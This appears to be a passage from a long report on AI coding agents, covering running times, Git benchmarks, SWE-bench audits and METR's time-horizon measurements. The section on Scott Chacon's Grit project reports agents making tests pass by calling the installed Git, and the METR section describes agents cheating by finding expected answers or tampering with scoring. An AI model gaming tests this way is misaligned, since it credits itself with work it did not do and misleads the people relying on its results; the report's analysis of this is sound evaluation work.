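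One of the tasks was to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 completed it in 50 steps and just over 40 minutes, or about 50 seconds per step. The other system, GTA1, took only slightly more steps, 54, but almost twice as long, because at each step it made extra model calls to generate several possible actions and choose the best one.

The same researchers also looked at how many steps were unnecessary. Two graduate students wrote out the shortest practical sequence of actions for each of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The paper reports that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its score on a measure of efficiency, rather than from simply counting steps. That score was 15.6% if every action counted as a step, and 9.6% if actions that needed no new screenshot, such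 as clicking on a field and typing into it, counted as one.

The efficiency score also includes a penalty for steps spent on failed tasks. If an agent wasted no steps when it succeeded but used half its allowance, on average, when it failed, its score would be half its success rate. The method would then give a ratio of 2 even though the agent's successes contained no surplus steps. The 2.7 therefore overstates the surplus on completed tasks. The students' sequences are better evidence that agents could save steps. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.2 separate actions on average, but an agent that grouped them sensibly would have to look at the screen only 4.5 times.

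### Running times in late 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, a developer who gave an agent an instruction usually had a reply within a minute. In logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the median request took 38 seconds, the mean was 4.3 minutes, and one request in a hundred took 44 minutes or longer. Waits of close to an hour had therefore become rare but had not disappeared. The logs come largely from academic researchers who build computer systems, and do not record whether the agent did the job correctly. They also include simple requests, since at least a quarter of all requests did not lead to a single command.

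Agents in these sessions had come to rely heavily on caching. Without it, a median step would have meant rereading about 119,000 tokens to take in 875 new ones. The logs cannot be used to measure how much of the improvement came from faster models, because they start in September 2025 and mix 23 models, and there is no comparable set from 2024.

Researchers were also looking for ways to overlap the loop's steps. The system described in *TomasuLLM* starts commands the model is expected to issue before it issues them. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this made the agent 1.31 times as fast, enough to cut an hour to about 46 minutes. If commands take up 35% of the time, running all of them while the model is working would make the agent at most 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.54, times as fast, because the model's own running time would remain.

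Desktop agents have become much more capable since *OSWorld-Human* timed them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the leading agents score 79–83% on the original benchmark, about double the best success rate in the earlier study. It also finds that taking more steps did not help agents complete more of its longer tasks, and that grouping actions mattered more. The older measurements of surplus steps come from weaker agents, but steps still account for much of the delay.

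The 74 minutes of 2024, the 7.8 minutes of early 2025 and the 38 seconds of 2026 can't be compared directly, because they come from different kinds of work. ExecutionAgent was setting up large, unfamiliar projects, Devin was working on an unpublished set of small tasks, and the developers in the logs asked for whatever they needed at the time. The first two figures are also means, while the third is a median. In the developers' logs, the mean is almost seven times as long as the median. Cognition's claim that Devin doubled its speed is the only one of these comparisons that follows a single product over time, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

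Agents have also taken on longer tasks, which increases running times. Cognition stopped each of Devin's SWE-bench runs after 45 minutes in 2024. The experiments in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allow two hours and 250 steps for tasks from the same family of benchmarks. *TomasuLLM* includes tests on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of much larger jobs, where the recorded runs contain between 301 and 7,677 commands each. An agent working through several thousand commands will run for many hours even if every step is quick. Running time is therefore a poor measure of an agent's speed unless we also know the task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the same job.

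## How agents handle commits, rebases and merge conflicts

Git can hold up an agent even after the code is finished. The effect of a Git command depends on the state of the repository, much of which isn't shown until it is queried. Some commands open an editor and wait for input, and others can rewrite or discard earlier work. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on these problems and found mostly poor results. Users in 2026 describe agents that handle Git easily, but the difference is partly because all three papers tested models released in 2025 or earlier.

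### Hidden state and uncommitted changes

The files in a project folder do not show which branch is current, which edits are uncommitted, or whether there are edits in the stash, Git's temporary storage for unfinished changes. The state of the remote is even harder to see, because the local repository only records where the remote's branches stood at the last fetch. An agent that relies on this record can wrongly treat its branch as up to date after a colleague has pushed new commits.

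Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2026), in *Git-Assistant*, give an example of how much a simple request can involve. A developer on a branch called feature_2 has edited some files. She wants the edits added to the latest version of another branch, feature_1, and pushed to the remote. Her local copy of feature_1 is out of date. The request fits in one sentence but takes eight commands:

1. Fetch the latest commits from the remote.
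2. Stash the edited files.
3. Switch to feature_1.
4. Pull the newer commits into it.
5. Take the edits back out of the stash, and resolve any conflict.
6. Select the edited files.
7. Commit them.
8. Push the commit.

If the agent skips the second command, Git may block the switch to feature_1 because switching would overwrite the edited files. Any later commands would then run on the wrong branch.

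The three researchers, at the bank JPMorganChase, built a tool that turns such requests into lists of commands, and compared three versions. In the first, the model received only the request. In the second, it also received the state of the repository, including the current branch, the modified files and the position of each branch relative to the remote. In the third, the model translated the request into goals, such as having one branch merged into another, and passed them to a planner instead of writing commands itself.

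The planner, a conventional search program, had a description of what must be true before each Git command can run and what the command changes. From these descriptions it worked out the shortest sequence of commands from the current state to the goals. It added a stash before a branch switch because the switch could not run without one.

Each version received 100 requests, made up of 25 tasks worded four ways each. A run counted as correct only if the resulting branches, tags and working folder matched a solution the researchers had prepared. They ran most of the tests with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and repeated them with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025.

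| Model and test | Request only | Request and repository state | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hand-built repository | 12% | 19% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, harder tasks in random repositories | 12% | 16% | 59% |
| o4-mini, hand-built repository | 19% | 24% | 34% |

When GPT-4o was given only the request in the hand-built repository, about 92% of its errors came from trying to switch branches or pull while uncommitted changes blocked the operation. Showing it the state of the repository eliminated most of the failed pulls, but about 90% of the remaining errors came from switching branches. GPT-4o had a list of the edited files in its context and still wrote commands that didn't account for them.

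This mistake was especially damaging in the test because the researchers had set up the hand-built repository so that edited files blocked a direct switch to three of its branches. The model also wrote the whole list of commands before the first one ran, whereas a coding agent would have seen Git's error message and could have added the missing stash at the next step. The instructions for the planner version also told the model to protect uncommitted changes, but the general notes for the other version did not. Adding a sentence with that reminder might have closed part of the gap.

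The results for o4-mini also make the planner seem less important. o4-mini's commands almost never failed, but the final state matched the prepared solution in only 34% of cases, often because o4-mini had handled the uncommitted edits differently. The requests did not always specify what to do with those edits, so a user might have accepted some of these results.

### Commands that wait for a person

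Interactive commands cause a different kind of failure. The command "git rebase -i" opens a text file that lists a series of commits, one per line. The user reorders the lines, or marks a commit to be removed, reworded or combined with the one before, then saves and closes the file. "git add -p" shows the uncommitted changes piece by piece and prompts the user to include or skip each one in the next commit.

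Both commands stall a harness, as the commit message editor does, but neither has a workaround as simple as the "-m" option. In an interactive rebase, the agent can replace the editor with a script that rewrites the list of commits, but it has to know this is possible and write the script correctly.

Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov (2025), in *GitGoodBench*, ran into this problem when they built a benchmark for Git tasks at JetBrains Research. They first gave GPT-4o plain access to a terminal. In these preliminary runs, for which they give no figures, the model made no meaningful progress and had particular difficulty with interactive commands. They then wrote special tools for each of the benchmark's three types of task:

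- **Merge conflicts.** The model must resolve every conflict in a merge. Its tools display a conflict with the lines around it, a complete file, or the differences between the two branches. A further tool replaces the current conflict with text that the model supplies.
- **Interactive rebase.** The model must tidy up a series of commits. The harness starts the rebase beforehand and puts the contents of all the commits in the context. The model edits the list of commits through a tool, so it never has to deal with an editor.
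- **Splitting changes into commits.** The model receives a large, disorganized set of changes, which Git has divided into pieces called hunks. It chooses the hunks for the next commit, and the harness then shows which ones remain.

These tools handled much of what makes Git hard. The model no longer had to find out the repository's state or work out how to operate interactive commands, so it mostly had to make judgements about code and history.

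The tasks came from active public projects in Python, Java and Kotlin, each with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and at least five contributors. For the merge tasks, Lindenbauer and colleagues looked for past merges with one to eight conflicts. For the rebase and splitting tasks, they looked for series of up to six consecutive commits that changed the same file, since such a series might be worth reordering or combining. They used each series for both tasks. The rebase task started from the existing commits, and the splitting task started from all their changes combined.

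There is no single correct way to arrange a commit history, so a language model judged GPT-4o's history against the developers' own. It considered the commit messages, whether the changes in each commit belonged together, and the order and size of the commits. Such judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the judge compared each pair in both orders, and GPT-4o's version had to win both times.

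In the published results, GPT-4o solved 16 of 60 rebase tasks (26.7%), 14 of 60 splitting tasks (23.3%) and 8 of 60 merges (13.3%), or 21.1% overall. No technical errors occurred in 88% of the runs, so most failures were results that did not meet the standard.

The rates for the rebase and splitting tasks are hard to interpret. Together they come to 30 out of 120, or a quarter, which is also what a judge would produce by tossing a coin for each comparison. Lindenbauer and colleagues see the similar rates for the two types as evidence that the judge was consistent, but coin tosses would have given similar rates too. The share of cases in which the judge's two verdicts agreed would be more informative. The standard was also high, because even if GPT-4o had arranged commits exactly as well as the developers did, a consistent judge would have preferred its version only about half the time.

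The benchmark is good evidence that GPT-4o needed a lot of help to operate Git, but weaker evidence of how well it arranged commits once it had that help.

### Resolving merge conflicts

The merge results are easier to interpret because the developers' own merges provide a reference answer. Seven of the eight merges GPT-4o solved had only one conflict. It solved one of the 13 merges with several conflicts in one file, and none of the 16 with conflicts spread over several files. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. GPT-4o had to resolve conflicts one at a time in a fixed order, and the right resolution of one can depend on another. For example, if a developer removes a function while resolving one conflict, any call to that function in another conflict has to go too.

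A merge counted as solved only if GPT-4o's text exactly matched the developers'. The prompt made this harder by encouraging the model to fix simple bugs it noticed, such as typing errors. Such a fix would have made a correct merge count as a failure unless the developers had made the same fix.

*Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) used a much larger collection and a slightly more lenient comparison. Schesch and Ernst replayed old merges from 1,439 public repositories and collected 7,938 conflict hunks in 11 programming languages. A hunk is one place where the two branches being merged disagree. The model saw both versions, the earlier text they came from, and up to 20 lines of code on either side. It had one attempt and no access to the rest of the project. The prompt told it to return the conflict unchanged if it was unsure what the developers intended.

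The comparison ignored comments and most differences in spacing. The table gives results for the six models that Schesch and Ernst tested on all 11 languages. The last column is calculated from the first two and excludes conflicts that a model returned unresolved.

| Model | Matched the developers | Differed | Left unresolved | Matches among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% | 56% |
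| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.5% | 26.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.6% | 32.0% | 37.3% | 49% |

Gemini, the best model, stayed below 60% overall, although it reached 62.5% on Java, one of the easier languages. It led largely because it attempted nearly every conflict. On the conflicts it attempted, Grok 4 matched the developers' resolutions at least as often as Gemini did, but it may have skipped the harder ones.

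A wrong merge can be worse for a programmer than an unresolved conflict, so caution has some value. Schesch and Ernst consider the case where a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Gemini's score across all languages would then be 52.6 − 2 × 42.1, or about −32, and the other five models would also score below zero.

That calculation is too harsh because it counts every resolution that differs from the developers' as wrong. Suppose both branches add an import (a line that makes another file's code available) at the same place. The merged program will usually work with the two lines in either order, but only the developers' order counts as a match. A model may also pick a different variable name or write the same logic differently. Schesch and Ernst therefore describe the match rate as a lower bound on correctness. They chose it over running each project's tests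 because that would have required a working installation of every project, and weak tests would have let some bad merges through.

Other features of the benchmark favour the models. The developers' merged code was public, so the commercial models had almost certainly seen it in training. Schesch and Ernst also removed any hunk in which one of the versions was longer than 20 lines, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases. The developers may also have merged some of the code incorrectly. It is therefore safer to use the benchmark to compare models than to read 52.6% as the share of conflicts Gemini could handle.

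Training made a large difference. Schesch and Ernst trained a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on 3,424 Java conflicts, giving it the highest reward for matching the developers' resolution exactly and a small one for leaving a conflict alone. Before this training, the model matched 13.4% of the Java conflicts in the benchmark and left 70.7% unresolved. Afterward it matched 58.9%, more than any of the commercial models except Gemini. Much of the gain came from attempting more conflicts, but its match rate among those it attempted also rose, from about 47% to 62%. A general model's poor score on this task therefore did not show that the task needed a much larger model.

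### Git in daily use in 2026

Willison describes a very different experience in his guide, where he writes that agents can deal with "the most Byzantine of merge conflicts" by working out the purpose of the new code and deciding how to combine the two versions. He also uses them for jobs that few developers enjoy, such as moving part of a project into a new repository while keeping its history, or writing the test script for "git bisect", a command that searches past commits for the one that introduced a bug. GitGoodBench has no bisect tasks.

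Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock also state in *Artifacts* that agents know Git's common uses and edge cases because models have seen so much of it in training. They offer no test results, and they had a commercial reason to make the claim, since they were announcing a Cloudflare storage product that agents operate through Git.

These accounts and the benchmark results can both be right. Willison's agents run on newer models than those in the three papers, and they work in a loop inside the actual project. An agent that meets a conflict can read the commits on both branches, search for other uses of a function, run the tests, and try again if they fail. The models in Merge-Bench received one fragment and answered once. Willison also applies a different standard, since he needs the merged code to work, whether or not it matches what another developer would have written.

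We don't know how much each of these differences contributes. A fair test would run a 2026 agent on the same merges with the projects installed and count the results that work. Willison gives no count of failures, and he is experienced enough to notice a bad merge that a beginner might accept.

Willison understates the risk of losing work when he says that everything in Git can be undone. This is nearly true of committed work, because Git keeps a log of recent positions, the reflog, which often makes it possible to find commits that no longer belong to any branch. Willison reports that agents are good at searching it. But the reflog does not contain edits that nobody ever committed or stashed, and Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues explain that the reset command can discard such edits while moving a branch back to an earlier commit. An agent that overlooks uncommitted changes could therefore destroy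 work that Git cannot recover. Committing or stashing changes before any risky command is an easy way to protect them. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues also note that combining or rebasing commits that are already on the remote requires a forced push, which replaces the remote's history. If a colleague has added commits there in the meantime, the push can remove them from the shared branch.

### Rewriting Git against its own tests

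Running the tests after a merge helps only as far as the tests cover what matters. In *Grit*, GitHub co-founder Scott Chacon describes a large project that exposed this limit. In the spring of 2026, he used coding agents to rewrite Git as a library that other programs could include. The new version was in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and he told the agents to make it pass Git's own suite of more than 42,000 tests.

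Early on, too many tests passed too quickly. Chacon found that agents had written functions that called the copy of Git already on the machine, which produced the correct output without the new program doing the work. He had to forbid this explicitly in the agents' instructions.

A subtler case involved SHA-256, a newer method that Git can use to compute the identifiers of commits and files. Some tests created a repository with the SHA-256 setting and checked that Git reported the setting correctly, but none of them then made a commit. The agents' program recorded and reported the setting, so the tests passed, but it still computed identifiers with the older method. Chacon discovered this only when he found that the program did not work in a SHA-256 repository.

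The tests could also make working code look broken. In mid-April, one of several agents working in parallel broke part of the program that ran the tests. The pass rate collapsed, and Chacon thought a huge amount of working code had been lost and nearly abandoned the project. In June an agent found the fault, and after the repair the pass rate jumped back to around 80%.

Some of the tests appear to have disturbed the Git settings or credentials on the agents' virtual machines, after which the agents could not push their finished work. Chacon often had to open a terminal on the machine, add the remote himself and push the commit, sometimes for a three-line change. He never found the exact cause. The situation was unusual because few projects replace the tool their agents need to deliver code.

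By June the new program passed 41,715 of 42,001 tests, or 99.3%. It contained more than 360,000 lines of code and had cost Chacon roughly $10,000 to $15,000. He had deliberately left out some parts of Git, such as its email features. He also warned that nobody had used the program for real work and that it might corrupt a repository. The pass rate is remarkable for a few weeks of part-time supervision, but given the SHA-256 episode, it is weak evidence that the program does everything Git does.

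### When agents outgrow Git

In 2026, Anthropic struggled with the volume of changes its agents produced. Nearly all the company's code is in one repository. According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), merges into it rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. On its engineering pages, Anthropic says source control was its "biggest development bottleneck" during this growth. It replaced Git for this repository with its own system, Scion, in five months.

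The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic's figures for its code repository. The history of the main branch alone took up almost 100 gigabytes, and a compressed copy of the current files took up more than 25 gigabytes. Automated builds and tests checked out the code about 25 million times a day. If each checkout had downloaded all the files, the traffic would have exceeded 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) a day. The company ran several hundred internal copies of the repository to spread the load, but these became harder to maintain as the number of merges grew.

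Git gives every user a complete copy of the project and its history, so people can work offline. But agents are always online and often need only a few files. GitLab, which is developing a competing solution that keeps Git, says that a single agent request can involve transferring five to ten gigabytes and spending more than 30 seconds on setup.

In Scion, a central server carries out commits, merges and rebases, and an agent downloads only the files it reads. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* reports that the time to check out code for tests and research jobs fell from minutes to seconds. Anthropic still considers Git's design right for most repositories and does not present Scion as a general replacement. Scion also depends on the company's own tools for reviewing and testing code.

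Seven people built Scion along with a code review tool and about half a dozen related systems, with Claude writing much of the code. In the passages that Second Thoughts quotes, all the engineers say Claude writes code better than they do, but they often had to tell it "no" when it broke a basic design constraint or added needless complexity. They still review every change, but now check its purpose instead of reading each line. This is Anthropic's description of its own project and model.

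Many teams put finished changes in a queue and test each one before it joins the main branch. According to @IT, a queue that locks the whole repository no longer works at Anthropic, where thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic now focuses on automated tests that run after the merge and before release, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. Since the changes have already merged by then, these are presumably conflicts that Git cannot detect, where two changes fit together as text but do not work together. None of the three benchmarks covers this kind of conflict, and @IT gives no figure for how often Claude's repairs are wrong.

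## Measuring agents by issues fixed and by task length

The Git benchmarks cover a small part of an agent's work and include no models released after 2025. Claims about how much coding agents have improved since 2023 mostly rely on two other measurements. SWE-bench, which Cognition used to evaluate Devin, counts how many real bug reports and feature requests a system resolves. The time horizon, developed by the nonprofit evaluation group METR, rates a system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

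### How an issue becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They first selected those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files, because a developer who changes the tests along with the code has usually added a check that the problem is gone. They then ran these tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the project installed and ran without errors. About one in 40 met all these criteria, which left 2,294 tasks.

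The system under test receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests, and must produce a patch. A scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that the developer's fix turned from failing to passing. It also runs other tests, a median of 51 per task, to check that the rest of the project still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

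In 60% of the tasks, a single test checks the fix itself. A patch can easily pass one test and still get other cases wrong. A good patch can also fail, because developers write tests for their own solution and sometimes include details that aren't in the issue. The Django error message that Devin could not have guessed was one such detail.

On average, the developers fixed an issue by changing 33 lines in one or two files, in a project of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The average issue was 195 words long, so a large part of the job is finding the code to change.

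### From 2% to saturation

Claude 2 scored its 1.96% in October 2023 without an agent loop. It could not search the project, so a conventional search program picked files whose words matched the issue and added as many to the model's context as the token limit allowed. In almost half of the tasks, a search with a limit of 27,000 tokens found none of the files that the developers had changed. A higher limit let in more of the right files, but the model's score fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens to 1.22% with 50,000, apparently because the extra code distracted it.

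Claude 2's patches were also often malformed, and the scoring program could apply only 43% of them to the code. An agent avoids much of the trouble with searching and formatting, but these problems explain only part of the result. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, cut down to the lines around the developers' changes, it still failed on 94% of the tasks.

In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), the subset was meant to address overly specific tests, vague descriptions and projects that were complicated to set up. When the subset was released, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of its tasks.

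That figure is not directly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96% or Devin's 13.86%, which both come from the full set. Removing unfair tasks raises a score without any change in the model. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained, which is about twice the 1.31% it resolved on the full set. Part of the apparent jump between March and August 2024 therefore comes from the change of tasks, but the published scores alone don't show how much.

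Scores on Verified kept rising, and by early 2026 the best agents had nearly saturated it. The benchmark could then no longer distinguish well between them, and the quality of the remaining tasks began to matter a great deal.

### OpenAI's audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because the audited ones were chosen for being troublesome. Even if the other 362 were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

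An agent that resolved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. An agent could score higher, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may accept others. But to score well above 84%, it would have to produce the particular solutions that the flawed tests accept, and the easiest way to do that is to have seen the developers' fixes before.

OpenAI also found evidence that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for this in 2023 by comparing results on older tasks with results on that year's tasks, which the models were less likely to have seen. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They took the small difference as a sign that the models were not simply reproducing later versions of the projects. The check was reasonable at the time, but it stops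 working once a model's training data extends past the newest task in the benchmark. Their proposal to keep adding new issues would have helped.

OpenAI concluded that Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. A second audit that year covered SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built on the same principle, and found about 30% of its public tasks broken. If no agent could pass any of those tasks, a score of 60% would mean the agent had resolved 86% of the sound ones. If some of the broken tasks accept wrong answers, the score is too high. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which error is larger.

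Most of the historical gain is real despite these flaws. Memorized fixes and a cleaner set of tasks cannot plausibly explain a rise from a few percent to near saturation, especially since the most common fault OpenAI found makes scores too low. But differences of a few points between the best agents of 2026 deserve little weight.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A SWE-bench score depends on which issues are in the set and means little outside it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure with a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They used tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter ones.

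METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks.

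Next, METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in total. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Each run has a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the result.

METR then fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as the logarithm of the task length increases. This logistic curve has the form

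probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction becomes 1/2. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^b.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 16 while the task length grows by a factor of 16. This makes b equal to 1. The odds are even when the task is four times as long as the short one, so the horizon is one hour. The curve then predicts success at every other length:

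| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

With the same slope and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, an agent's predicted success rate on a two-minute task would be 64%, so it would fail about one time in three. The failure rate on two-minute Git chores could differ, because METR's tasks are not Git chores and a real curve can have a different slope.

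The probability describes a mixture of tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied between runs only on the rest. A user who retries a failed task may therefore be retrying one that the agent cannot do.

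### What a one-hour horizon means

A one-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent works. The agent's running time does not count as long as it stays within the limits, so an agent that spent an hour on a commit that a programmer could make in one minute would have completed a one-minute task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look up less.

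People easily confuse the two. The summary at the top of *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news item, says that the latest models solve eight-hour expert tasks in under two hours. The article itself lists tasks of up to eight hours and a horizon of about two hours for OpenAI's o3, so the summary seems to have mistaken the horizon, a measure of difficulty, for working time. Epoch AI describes the horizon as based on the longest task that a model can complete, which is also misleading, because the agent in the example above completed one in five of the tasks that were four times as long as its horizon.

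The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors had never seen the projects, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Somebody who knows the code might need far less time. Repeating a task does not make it longer by METR's measure. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

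### The values from 2023 to 2026

The following values come from METR. The first four are from its January 2026 table, which predates a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
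| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours, after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Task length grew unevenly during the period of the early agents. Wikipedia's table of METR's estimates lists about four minutes for GPT-4, its November 2023 version, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On this measure, the models themselves hardly improved for a year, then reached an hour in less than another year.

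Some changes in the series come only from changes in how METR measures the agents. GPT-5's horizon rose 56%, from two hours and 17 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and a different system for running them. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. In March, it fixed a mistake in regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme results. Before the fix, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14 hours and 30 minutes.

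The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each human time as exact, although some are estimates or come from very few attempts. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 26 minutes to two hours and 18 minutes.

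METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are because the people who gave up had spent time on them too. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these attempts, the horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because professionals usually know the project they are working on. Both can be right, since the first point is about how to calculate a newcomer's time and the second is about whether a newcomer is the right person to compare an agent with.

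A tenfold increase in the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

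Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizon grew 17-fold, but about three quarters of that range, on a logarithmic scale, lies in the flat stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 it grew only about fivefold, but all of that growth was beyond 30 minutes, so the later gain may well have been larger in terms of difficulty. For routine work, the flat stretch also means that a two-minute task and a 20-minute task from METR's collection may be about equally hard for an agent, whatever the fitted curve predicts.

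METR's test set has few longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies also train their models to do. The post argues that progress on them may not carry over to work that gets less attention in training, but it does not accuse the companies of training for METR's chart.

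The largest values are the least certain because there are few longer tasks to compare them with. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The entry for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a sign that the model had reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure.

### How cheating changes the result

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting its scoring, for example by finding the expected answer or interfering with the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such cheating in the runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

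These decisions make a modest difference for most models but made a large one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust.

A range this wide is possible because the curve has to extend far beyond the tasks. Another invented example makes this clear. An agent honestly completes 75% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. It also cheats in 15% of the runs on the shorter tasks and 25% of those on the longer ones, and its remaining runs fail. The formula then gives these horizons:

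| Treatment of cheating | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 75% | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 88% | 67% | 33 hours |
| Count as success | 90% | 75% | 64 hours |

If the agent cheated in 30% of the runs on the longer tasks instead of 25%, counting the cheating runs as successes would give a horizon of 171 hours. That is almost triple the result at 25%, even though the agent has never attempted a task longer than 16 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the success rate most on the longer tasks, where honest success is rarest. This flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

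Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may underrate the agent, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not do, but it seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. For someone who wants the work done, counting cheating as failure is the most useful. The 11.3 hours is therefore a better guide than the 270 hours to what GPT-5.6 Sol could deliver, though even 11.3 would be too high if the reviewers missed some cheating.

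### Longer tasks and real work

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes additional tasks, some far longer than the old ones and others more open-ended.

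Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse when success required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can most easily train models by trial and error on software tasks that can be checked automatically, so SWE-bench and the older time horizons probably show agents at their best.

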